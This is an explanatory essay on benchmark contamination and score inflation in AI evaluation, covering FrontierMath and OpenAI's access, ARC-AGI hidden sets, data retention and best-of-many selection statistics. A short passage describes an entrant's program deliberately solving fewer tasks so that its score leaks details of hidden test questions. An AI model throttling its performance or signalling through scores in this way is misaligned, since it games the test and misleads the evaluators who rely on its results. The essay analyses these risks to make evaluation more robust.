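A model that scored 80% on the old images would score 68.6% on the new ones, a drop of 11.4 points. A model that scored 60% would drop 13.6 points. More accurate models, which were mostly the later ones, dropped less.

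That pattern is evidence against overfitting. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts: chance, a difference in difficulty between the two test sets, and the effect of tuning models to the old test. With 10,000 images, chance could account for only about a point. If tuning were responsible, later models should have lost more, because researchers had more time to tune them. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images in the new set. When they built a test set from only their easiest candidate photographs, the models recovered almost exactly their original scores.

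The experiment shows how hard it is to copy a test. The team followed the original method closely and still produced a set more than ten points harder. That gap is about as large as most of the drops on SWE-bench Pro, where nobody matched the private code to the public code. The experiment doesn't measure contamination of the kind OpenAI found, because the image models had not trained on the test photographs.

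Recht and colleagues point to a design that would avoid the problem. The creators of a benchmark could collect twice as many questions as they need, split them at random so that the halves differ only by chance, and keep one half hidden for several years.

### Public and hidden ARC tasks

ARC-AGI-2 comes fairly close to that design, since ARC Prize matched its sets using human results. When ARC Prize verifies open-source systems, it allows a gap between public and hidden scores of 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, 10 on ARC-AGI-1 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3, because the public and hidden sets of the last two differ more in difficulty. A system could therefore score 10 points higher on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks than on the hidden ones, and ARC Prize would not treat that as a sign of overfitting.

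The best current models score too close to the maximum on the hidden tasks for their public scores to be much higher. GPT-6.2's public scores could exceed its hidden scores by at most 1.5 points on ARC-AGI-1, 4.2 points on ARC-AGI-2, and zero on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked, since a model that had seen both sets would do equally well on them. But the gap also narrows when models learn to solve nearly all the tasks, so this check is least useful for the strongest models.

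### How many points

The best-controlled measurement is still GSM1k, which found inflation of up to 8 points for the worst affected models of 2024 and close to zero for the leading ones. The result for the leading models is not a reliable guide to how much inflation to expect from their 2026 counterparts on harder tests. The leading models of 2024 had little to gain on grade-school arithmetic, and OpenAI's audit found that models from three leading companies could reproduce material from SWE-bench Verified.

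Public coding tests plausibly inflate those models' scores by several points. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 should not have been able to solve suggest inflation of about six points, and the drops of 5 to 16 points on SWE-bench Pro could reflect more. But nobody has measured how much of those drops comes from memorisation and how much from task difficulty, so inflation of ten points or more is possible but unproven. There is little evidence that scores consist mostly of memorised answers, since the four models in the table still solved 43% to 52% of the commercial tasks.

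Several points matter when the leading models are close. GPT-5.4 is second of the four models on SWE-bench Pro's public split, 2.4 points behind Muse Spark 1.1, but last on the commercial split. On ImageNet, the rankings stayed the same because the harder images lowered every model's score by a similar amount. Contamination can inflate some models' scores more than others, because it depends on what each company put in its training data.

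## Who may see the questions: OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Anyone could have downloaded the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but OpenAI has material from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems, that its competitors lack. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, holds most of the official solutions, and has used its FrontierMath scores to promote its models. How far those scores can be trusted depends partly on what OpenAI did with the problems.

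More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original set. Yang-Hui He, who wrote problems for the hardest tier, recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each answer in that tier had to be a single number of at least about 20 digits. Nobody can guess such a number. Because marking is automatic, a developer with the answer key can score every new version of a model as often as it likes.

### From the launch to the clarification

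Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of 25.2%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark with a footnote thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder. Readers could not tell from the footnote that OpenAI had any of the problems.

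In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and the contractor said most of them believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He acknowledged that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use them to train models.

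Epoch AI then published a fuller account of the terms, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems of the main set, now called Tiers 1 to 3, and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's model on them and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. OpenAI therefore had a say in whether outside experts could check the problems and whether rivals could have them.

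Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, describes this as an agreement between the two companies to keep their partnership secret until o3. That fairly describes the contract, but Epoch AI had asked for permission before the November launch and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement.

OpenAI later paid for the research-level Tier 4 on somewhat different terms. The next table shows what OpenAI had access to when Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The table leaves out the 12 published problems.

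| | Problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Held-out subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

In Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI has the text of every problem, including the 53 whose solutions Epoch AI holds back. In Tier 4, Epoch AI holds back both the text and the solutions of 20 problems.

### Where Epoch AI's statements differ

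Besiroglu first described the held-out subset as "unseen-by-OpenAI" and implied that Epoch AI could already use it to verify scores. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch AI was still developing it. Epoch AI later confirmed in its clarification that the set was unfinished and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. Epoch AI therefore had no held-out subset with which to verify o3's score when OpenAI announced it.

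Accounts of the secrecy also differ. Besiroglu blamed the contract for the late disclosure. Epoch AI later wrote that the contract only barred it from naming OpenAI in public without permission, and that it could have told contributors an AI company was paying. Both statements can be true, but the second makes the contract a weaker excuse, because a mathematician who objected to working for AI developers could have refused without knowing which one was involved.

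The clarification covers ownership and access in some detail but does not mention the verbal agreement on training. Readers have to rely on Besiroglu's earlier comment for it.

Some later accounts date the full disclosure too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) dates the disclosure of both OpenAI's funding and its access to the day o3 was announced. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support that day, but by its own account did not explain the access and ownership until the following month.

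### What OpenAI could do without training on the problems

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. This goes further than the verbal agreement, since a developer can use a test to guide its work without training on it. Glazer also believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, though he said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test. OpenAI announced o3 about six weeks after FrontierMath's launch, which left little time to build the model around the benchmark, but OpenAI may have received some problems before the launch.

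McAleese also said OpenAI had a reason for restraint, since hard, uncontaminated tests are very valuable. A company that trains on its best test can no longer use it to measure how good its models are. But a test is useful to a developer largely because it shows which changes to a model work, and McAleese said OpenAI had not used FrontierMath for that.

Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI progress, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the problems directly or indirectly, and whether it had used them to generate similar training material. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about its use of the problems when his report appeared on January 21. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer described the episode as the "collapse" of FrontierMath.

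Training on the problems themselves is the crudest way to use them, and the verbal agreement forbids it. Several other uses would not clearly break that agreement:

- OpenAI could score many versions of a model on the problems and release the one that does best.
- It could adjust the prompt, the tools or the amount of computing power until the score rises.
- It could see which areas of mathematics the problems cover and buy or generate practice material in those areas.
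- It could use the written solutions to judge whether a method for grading a model's reasoning works.

In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post from early 2025, a mathematician who had written one of the benchmark's problems said that OpenAI was probably improving its models against FrontierMath, "at least indirectly". He offered no direct evidence.

Suppose OpenAI tests ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 25%, on the 237 problems whose solutions it has, and picks the version with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about four points above that version's true accuracy. Part of that gain would disappear when Epoch AI ran the chosen version again, so luck alone would add about four points at most.

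The other uses are harder to quantify, and some would make the model better at mathematics. If OpenAI noticed that its models were weak in algebraic geometry and trained them on new problems in that field, users would benefit. But the model's FrontierMath score would then overstate its ability in fields the benchmark doesn't cover, and a comparison with Anthropic's or Google's models would be unfair because neither company has the same information.

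A written agreement would have been better than a verbal one. Lawyers could have defined the forbidden uses, and an employee who knew of a breach could have reported a violation of a specific term. A written agreement would have done less to reassure outsiders, who can't inspect OpenAI's training data or internal tests regardless of its terms.

### How o3's score fell from 25% to 10%

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI tested it and published a score of about 10% on April 18. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* and Gülen's (2025) *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* both reported this score and compared it with the score of about 25% that OpenAI had announced in December.

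Chance cannot explain a 15-point gap. OpenAI's result probably came from an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, and Epoch AI used 290. At those sizes, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons why OpenAI's results were higher than Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have used better software around the model, given the model more computing power for each problem, or tested it on an easier set of problems.

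The selection of problems probably does not explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 correct answers. Even if all 180 of the earlier problems were among the 290, and all 29 correct answers came from them, the released model would have scored 16% on the earlier set, nine points below OpenAI's figure.

The model had also changed. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use, according to Candid.Technology. ARC Prize had found a similar fall on its hidden puzzles, to which OpenAI had no special access.

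Epoch AI and OpenAI had already published different scores for a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it could run Python code, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Glazer explained in a comment on the LessWrong post that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could.

Memorised solutions don't explain these gaps well. If o3 had learned the answers in training, it could have repeated them in Epoch AI's test as well as in OpenAI's, since most of the problems were probably the same. The score would then have fallen from 25% to 10% only if the released model had lost what the earlier one had memorised. A difference in computing power or software is a simpler explanation, though OpenAI could have used the problems to find the setup that worked best.

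OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored more than 28% on the hardest of the three tiers, only slightly below its overall score. This detail fits memorisation somewhat better, since a model that recalls answers should do about as well on hard problems as on easy ones. Epoch AI ran the model at medium effort and found that it did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. But OpenAI had used the high-effort setting, and long reasoning could also narrow the difference between tiers.

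*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* offers another explanation. It reports that on problems from a Hungarian high-school competition that asks for proofs, o3-mini did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader. It concludes that many FrontierMath problems, even in the hardest tier, must need fewer new ideas than the problems' writers had thought, because problems with a numerical answer tend to reward knowledge and calculation. If this is right, a model could score well on FrontierMath without memorising anything and still be a weak mathematician.

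Epoch AI's test in April did not settle whether OpenAI's access had helped, because the published score combined the problems whose solutions OpenAI had with the rest of the 290. Settling this requires separate scores for the two groups.

### Do OpenAI's models do better on the problems it has?

Epoch AI published separate scores for GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026. On Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the 53 in the held-out subset. Epoch AI noted that the difference is not statistically significant.

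To check this, assume that the model's true accuracy is the same in both groups. It solved half of the 290 problems overall, so the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( 0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53) ) = 0.076

or 7.6 percentage points. A gap of ten points is about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, nearly one time in five.

But by the same arithmetic, the test is weak. A gap must be at least about 15 points to be significant at the conventional threshold. If OpenAI's access gave it a 15-point advantage, the test would detect it only about half the time. The advantage would have to be about 21 points for an 80% chance of detection. The test would almost certainly miss the four points that OpenAI could gain by picking the luckiest of ten versions.

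If the observed gap is real, it is also large enough to matter. A model with a true accuracy of 42% would reach 52% by memorising about 17% of the solutions, according to the formula for memorised questions, p + c(1 − p). In that case, GPT-5.4 Pro would have scored 42% instead of 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 without memorisation. The data are about equally consistent with this possibility and with no advantage.

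A larger held-out subset would help, but not enough to detect a five-point advantage reliably. If Epoch AI had held out half of the 290 problems, the standard error of the difference in scores would still have been 5.9 points. Reliable detection would take nearly 1,600 problems in each group, far more than mathematicians have written for FrontierMath.

The comparison has another weakness besides size. It can detect an advantage from having the solutions, but not one from having the questions. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems, so it could have paid mathematicians to solve the 53 held-out ones or trained a model on variations of them. Either would raise the score on both groups and leave the gap unchanged.

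Tier 4 avoids that issue because, under its agreement, OpenAI received neither the statements nor the solutions of the 20 held-out problems. Epoch AI has published results for three OpenAI models in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, *FrontierMath Tier 4* and its post on GPT-5.4.

| Model | Solved of the 28 OpenAI has | Solved of the 20 held out | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) | 0.25 |
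| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) | 0.07 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers like these. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems. If the 20 held-out problems had been picked at random, the 18 solved problems would be divided between the two groups at least this unevenly about 7% of the time.

All three models did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI does not have. Epoch AI accurately concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's results that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", but this doesn't show that OpenAI's access had no effect. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the difference is larger than chance would usually produce, and access to the solutions can hardly have made the model worse, so the held-out problems are probably easier, which could hide a benefit from access.

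If so, the lower score on the other 28 could still include some benefit from access. Suppose a model of the same ability that had never seen any of the problems would solve 50% of the held-out group and only 10% of the 28. GPT-5.2 Pro's 18% on the 28 would then be eight points too high, even though it is far below 50%. The table's three rows also provide little more evidence than one row would, because the models solved many of the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved between them.

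Epoch AI tested all three models before it corrected errors in the benchmark, and those errors could have made the groups unequal. If more of the faulty problems were among OpenAI's 28, every model would have scored lower on that group.

Epoch AI could separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of access by publishing the same split for models from other companies. Suppose a Google model solved 15% of OpenAI's 28 problems and 55% of the held-out 20, a gap of 40 points. GPT-5.4 Pro's gap was 30 points, so the ten-point difference would be an estimate of how much access helped it. The estimate would be rough with so few problems, but the same comparison on Tiers 1 to 3 would be more precise. Publishing these scores would not reveal any questions.

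Epoch AI has the records of its own tests, so it could also count how often each company's models gave an official answer that was wrong and that Epoch has since corrected.

Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by entering the Tier 4 problems, including the held-out ones, on the ChatGPT website. The text of all 48 problems, but not the solutions, had therefore passed through OpenAI's servers before Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro.

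Google's developers had much less access. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a test of the company's research system on Tier 4 in which Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers. The developers did not see the problems or watch the system work. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, a record at the time and five more than GPT-5.4 Pro, though Google had not limited how much computing it could use.

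Anthropic has no access to FrontierMath's unpublished problems either, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version of Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 75%. A developer evidently doesn't need the solutions to do well, and having them did not keep OpenAI in the lead, though GPT-5.5 might have scored lower without them.

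OpenAI's more recent models are slightly ahead again, at a little over 90%, according to Yang-Hui He. At that level, testing on the held-out subset can reveal little more, because memorised solutions could add at most about ten points to a score. Epoch AI's page for the corrected Tier 4 gives no separate scores for the held-out problems.

### Conflicts of interest at other benchmark makers

Scale AI, which runs SWE-bench Pro and helped to create Humanity's Last Exam, has a different conflict of interest because it sells training data to the companies whose models it ranks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that such a company has an incentive to design tests on which its customers do well. Even if the company leaks no questions, the training material it writes may resemble its tests, which would give its customers' models relevant practice.

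Scale AI gained a second conflict of interest in June 2025, when Meta agreed to buy 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has since outscored GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on both the public and the private commercial tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Nothing in the scores suggests that Meta saw the private tasks. A model trained on them should show an unusually small drop from the public tasks to the private ones, but Muse Spark 1.1's drop was about twice as large as Claude Opus 4.6's.

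*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* proposes that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to developers. It also suggests separating the part of a company that sells data from the part that runs tests, as financial firms must do with departments whose interests conflict. Separation would do more than disclosure to prevent a leak, but outsiders would struggle to check it, and it would not remove an owner's interest in the result.

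In its clarification, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information about each benchmark from the start. It has largely done so since. It discloses on the FrontierMath pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and it gives the exact numbers in its post on GPT-5.4.

Epoch AI also disclosed a payment from Elon Musk's company xAI, which funded a test of its Grok 4 model in July 2025 and provided computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and published a score of 2% on Tier 4, with a note that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems. The low score is some evidence that the payment did not buy a good result. Paying for a single test is also a smaller conflict of interest than owning the questions, because xAI received no answer key.

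If readers know that a sponsor has seen a benchmark's questions, they can allow for its advantage when they compare scores, but they can't tell how large that advantage is. The ARC Prize Foundation is stricter and doesn't let donors see its hidden tasks. Epoch AI partly adopted this approach for Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded, by withholding 20 of the problems from OpenAI.

It is unclear whether Epoch AI could have insisted on more in 2024. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before OpenAI provided the money, and an earlier pilot had depended on the investor Nat Friedman. Besiroglu later said that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians, but that concerns disclosure rather than access. A sponsor that wanted only an independent measurement would not need the solutions, and a benchmark maker could offer it early scores instead. FrontierMath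 Erdős avoids the question of who gets the solutions because its problems had no known solutions when the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them.

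## Whether hidden questions survive repeated testing by developers

A developer can learn from a hidden test that it doesn't own. Whenever someone tests a commercial model, its developer receives the questions and later learns the score. The developer could keep the questions and train on them. Even with only the scores, it could submit many versions of the model and publish the luckiest result.

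### What zero data retention promises

Under zero data retention, as Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes it, the company stores no copy of a prompt or response after returning the response. The text still has to be in the memory of Anthropic's computers while the model processes it.

Anthropic also promises not to train on stored customer data without the customer's permission. Zero retention is the stronger protection, because nobody can later read, steal or accidentally train on text that no longer exists.

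The promise has exceptions. Anthropic may keep data if the law requires it, and may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it. Coloured grids are unlikely to be flagged, but a hidden test of hacking or dangerous biology easily could be, and its owner would have particular reason to want the questions deleted.

Testers can also lose zero-retention protection by mistake. Anthropic's batch service, which processes many prompts together, keeps data for 29 days, and its code-execution tool can keep data for up to 30 days. Anthropic doesn't block customers with zero-retention agreements from using either. The agreements also don't cover its consumer chat products, so a tester who entered questions on its chat site, as Epoch AI did on ChatGPT, would not be protected.

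An outsider can't verify that a provider has kept its promise not to save test questions. The tester gets the same answer whether or not the provider has saved a copy of the question. A contract lets the tester sue over a breach, but only if the tester learns of it. An auditor could inspect the provider's systems, but would have to find every log, backup and debugging tool that might hold a copy.

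The test's owner could look for indirect evidence of training by sending a company only half of the hidden tasks for a year and then testing a new model on all of them. If the company had trained on the half it received, the new model should do better on that half. But with 120 tasks, the standard error of the difference between the halves is about nine points for a model that solves 50%, so the gap would have to be about 18 points or more to be statistically significant. For a model that would solve 95% of the tasks anyway, memorisation could add at most five points, which the check would almost certainly fail to detect.

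Writing for the ARC Prize Foundation, Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that the semi-private tasks "carry some risk of leakage" because the foundation has sent them to commercial services. They call the fully private set "theoretically free from leakage".

The risk that a developer keeps the hidden tasks grows with the number of developers tested. ARC Prize lists ARC-AGI-2 scores for 38 entries dated between June 9 and November 20, 2026, from 14 developers. If each developer had a 2% chance of keeping the tasks, deliberately or by accident, the chance that at least one of the 14 had done so would be 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about one in four. A developer that kept the tasks to itself would inflate only its own scores, but if the tasks reached the public web, they could end up in every developer's training data.

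### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and began requiring 30 days of data retention for it the same day. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule to the company's most capable models, including for customers who had zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through, and a system that discards each prompt immediately can't connect them.

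By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in limited circumstances, such as after an automated system flags a conversation, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company did not adopt the policy in order to train on business customers' data.

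These assurances did not satisfy the ARC Prize Foundation. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over its semi-private questions.

Both sides had good reasons. Anthropic needed to compare requests over time to catch attackers, and exempting every customer who asked would have left gaps in its monitoring. The foundation had told readers that it required more than trust from everyone, but it would have had to trust that nobody misused its tasks during the 30 days.

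ARC Prize has since listed Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3. The date beside the scores is the model's release date, so the listing doesn't show when the foundation ran the tests or on what terms. Anthropic most likely made an exception to its 30-day retention rule, because the foundation's policy still requires zero retention and Anthropic's documentation allows it for these models with the company's express authorisation. The missing ARC-AGI-3 score is weak evidence of a continuing dispute, because Claude Opus 5.5, which is not subject to the 30-day rule, has none either.

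Anthropic changed its general terms on September 1. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring still analyses the data, but it sends any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company says this can give protection equivalent to zero retention. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

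Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this to customers' "own internal business applications", and Anthropic may change or withdraw it. Running a public leaderboard doesn't obviously qualify, so a benchmark's owner may still need special permission.

Customer-held storage would suit a benchmark's owner fairly well, because the owner would control the stored copy and could delete it. The owner would still have to trust that no other copy existed. The owner could also reach the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, where the cloud company, not Anthropic, keeps the 30-day copy. But Amazon and Google develop AI models too, so this would move the risk to another developer.

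A provider can change its terms whenever it releases a model, and safety monitoring gives it a reason to store more data from its strongest models. The owner of a semi-private test may then have to either leave out the model readers most want to know about or expose the questions to the provider.

### The best of ten equal versions

Perfect deletion would still leave the scores. Suppose a company submits k versions of a model to a hidden test, all with the same true accuracy p, and publishes only the highest score. If each version's luck is independent and roughly follows a bell curve, the expected value of the highest score is

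p + mₖ × SE

where SE is the standard error of one score. The multiplier mₖ is the average of the largest of k random draws from a standard bell curve:

mₖ = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the density of the curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The formula adds up the cases in which any one of the k draws lands at x and the other k − 1 fall below it. For ten versions, the multiplier is 1.54. At a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error on 100 questions is 4.9 points, so the best of ten versions will score 7.5 points too high on average. On 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.55 points, and the best of ten will score 2.4 points too high on average.

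| Versions submitted | Multiplier | Gain on 100 questions (points) | Gain on 1,000 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.3 | 3.9 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of submissions. Going from 10 submissions to 100 raises the gain by less than two thirds, while making the test ten times longer cuts the gain by more than two thirds. A company that submits 100 versions to a 1,000-question test gains less than one that submits five versions to a 100-question test.

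Choosing the best of several related versions raises the score less, because the versions share much of their luck. If a test happens to contain many questions that suit a company's models, all ten versions score higher, and choosing the best one gains only from the luck that differs between them. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of ten versions on a 100-question test gains about 3.8 points instead of 7.5.

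Versions may also differ in real ability, in which case choosing the highest scorer tends to yield a better model. Suppose the true accuracies of ten versions vary around 60% with a standard deviation of three points. On a 100-question test, the highest score will be about 8.8 points above the group's average, but only 2.4 of those points will reflect ability. On a 1,000-question test, the highest score will be about 5.2 points above the average, and 4.1 of those points will reflect ability. Developers who use the longer test will therefore tend to get a less inflated score and choose a better model.

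Testing on a second, unused set of questions removes the gain from picking the best of many entries, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over. In the 2025 ARC Prize competition, for example, 1,455 teams made about ten entries each. If a team's entries could all solve 24% of such tasks, their scores on the 120 semi-private tasks would have had a standard error of 3.9 points. The best of ten independent entries would have scored about 30% on the running leaderboard, or somewhat less if the entries were closely related. That same entry would have scored about 24% on the fully private tasks.

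A final set stops each team's own choice of entry from inflating its score, but luck still affects the ranking. The winner is the highest scorer among many teams, some of which will have been lucky on the final tasks. The second and third teams in 2025 scored 16.5% and 12.6%, a difference of fewer than five tasks out of 120.

### Using each score to choose the next change

Developers tend to make a change, check the score, and keep the change if the score rose, and they rarely submit ten unrelated versions at once. Score gains due to luck can accumulate across these changes, even though each version closely resembles the one before.

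Suppose a change has no real effect on a model's ability, but alters its results on four of 100 questions, each of which it is as likely to gain as to lose. The score rises by four points one time in 16 and by two points four times in 16. If the developer keeps the change only when the score rises, the average gain is

(1 × 4 + 4 × 2) / 16 = 0.75 points

After ten such changes, the score will have risen by up to about 7.5 points, even though the model has not improved. The real figure would be slightly lower, because the more questions a model already answers correctly by chance, the more correct answers it can lose with the next change. If the developer instead tried the ten changes separately on the original model and kept the best, the gain would be about 2.9 points.

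Even in an offline competition, scores can reveal something about the questions. Entrants can't see the tasks, but their code reads them while it runs. An entrant whose program can solve 60 tasks could have it solve fewer in order to convey information through the score. For instance, the program could count how many tasks keep the grid the same size, then solve exactly that many.

Stealing whole tasks this way would be slow. A score from 0 to 60 has 61 possible values, so each submission reveals at most log₂ 61, or about 5.9, bits of information. A 10-by-10 grid in ten colours contains up to 332 bits, so a team would need about 56 submissions to copy one grid, and each task has several grids. Tuning a system to the running score is more practical.

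### Evidence from repeated testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised private testing on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers could privately test many variants of a model there before deciding which to release. The site's operators disputed the criticism.

If the site counts only votes cast after a chosen variant's release, the variant's published rating loses any boost from earlier luck, just as its score would on a second set of questions. If the site pools old and new votes, the boost shrinks as new votes arrive. For a variant chosen after 3,000 votes that then collects another 9,000, about a quarter of the original boost remains.

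Private testing can be unfair even if luck doesn't inflate the final rating. A company that tests twenty variants learns more about what voters like than a company that tests one, and can release the variant they like most. That model's rating then reflects voters' real preferences, but may be a poor measure of whether its answers are correct.

ARC-AGI-1 had a fixed set of 100 private tasks, which its makers used repeatedly to score competition entries. They became concerned that entrants were overfitting to those tasks, even though the entrants had never seen them. This is plausible with so few tasks. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is five points, so the best of 100 equally good and independent entries would, on average, score more than 12 points too high. A measured drop in scores on new tasks of equal difficulty would be stronger evidence than the makers' concern, but ARC-AGI-2 can't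 provide it because its tasks are harder.

The best evidence that repeated testing does little harm comes from Kaggle. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) compared competitors' scores on the running leaderboards, where they had submitted repeatedly, with their scores on separate final sets, and found little overfitting. The ImageNet experiment by Recht and colleagues also supports this conclusion, since models ranked in almost the same order on new photographs after years of tuning to the old ones.

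Differences in test size can explain much of the apparent conflict. If a developer tests ten versions of a model that are all truly 60% accurate, the best score will be too high by chance. On 10,000 questions, the size of ImageNet's replacement set, it will be about 0.75 points too high on average, a tenth of the gain on 100 questions. Finding little overfitting on large test sets therefore doesn't show that a set of 100 or 120 puzzles is safe.

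Kaggle competitors also know that a different set of questions will decide the prize, so tuning their systems to the running leaderboard hurts their chances of winning. But a company that can announce the same score it used to choose its model has an incentive to tune to that test.

The ARC Prize leaderboard for commercial models has some features of each case. Its test sets are as small as the old private set, and companies announce their scores on the semi-private tasks. But the foundation chooses which models to test, so a company can't submit dozens of versions at will.

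The leading models' scores are now so close that choosing the best of several versions to report could change their order. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 93.8%. If a developer tested ten independent versions on 120 tasks, each with a true accuracy of 95%, the best would be expected to score about three points higher by chance, more than the two-point gap between these models. There is no evidence that either company selected its model this way.

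### Caps, delays, final sets and retirement

A cap on submissions is easy to impose, but it has to be strict to work on a small test. A company that can submit three versions instead of ten still gains about 4.1 points from selection on a 100-question test. A cap of one removes the selection effect, as long as the company can't enter again under another name or through a partner.

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* bars companies from using the tests for development but doesn't limit how many versions of a model can be tested. The 30-day deadline for publishing a score starts only at release, so it never applies to models that a company doesn't release. A company could in principle have several candidates tested and release only the one that scored best. The foundation could close this gap by publishing how many unreleased versions of each model it had tested.

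The ARC Prize Foundation tests some models at several levels of reasoning effort, and readers usually notice the highest score. Its page on Claude Opus 5 reports 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at the maximum level and 88.3% at the next level down, and the main results table shows the higher figure. Highlighting the highest score is a mild form of selection. The difference may be real, since more reasoning often helps, but it amounts to two or three tasks out of 120.

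Rounding scores does little against a company that submits many versions at once. If the owner of a 100-question test reports scores to the nearest five points, a company choosing among ten equally capable versions can still see which ones did best. Luck adds about 6.9 points to the chosen version's score on average, compared with 7.5 without rounding. Rounding works better against step-by-step tuning, because it hides most two-point changes in score, so the developer can't tell which modifications to keep. An owner can get a similar effect by reporting a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin.

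Delaying scores works better than rounding them if the delay lasts until the developer has chosen its final version, because the developer then can't use the scores to make that choice. It can still use them when it builds its next model, so a delay protects a single comparison better than it protects a test that stays in use for years. Companies may also be less willing to cooperate if they have to release a model before they learn how it scored.

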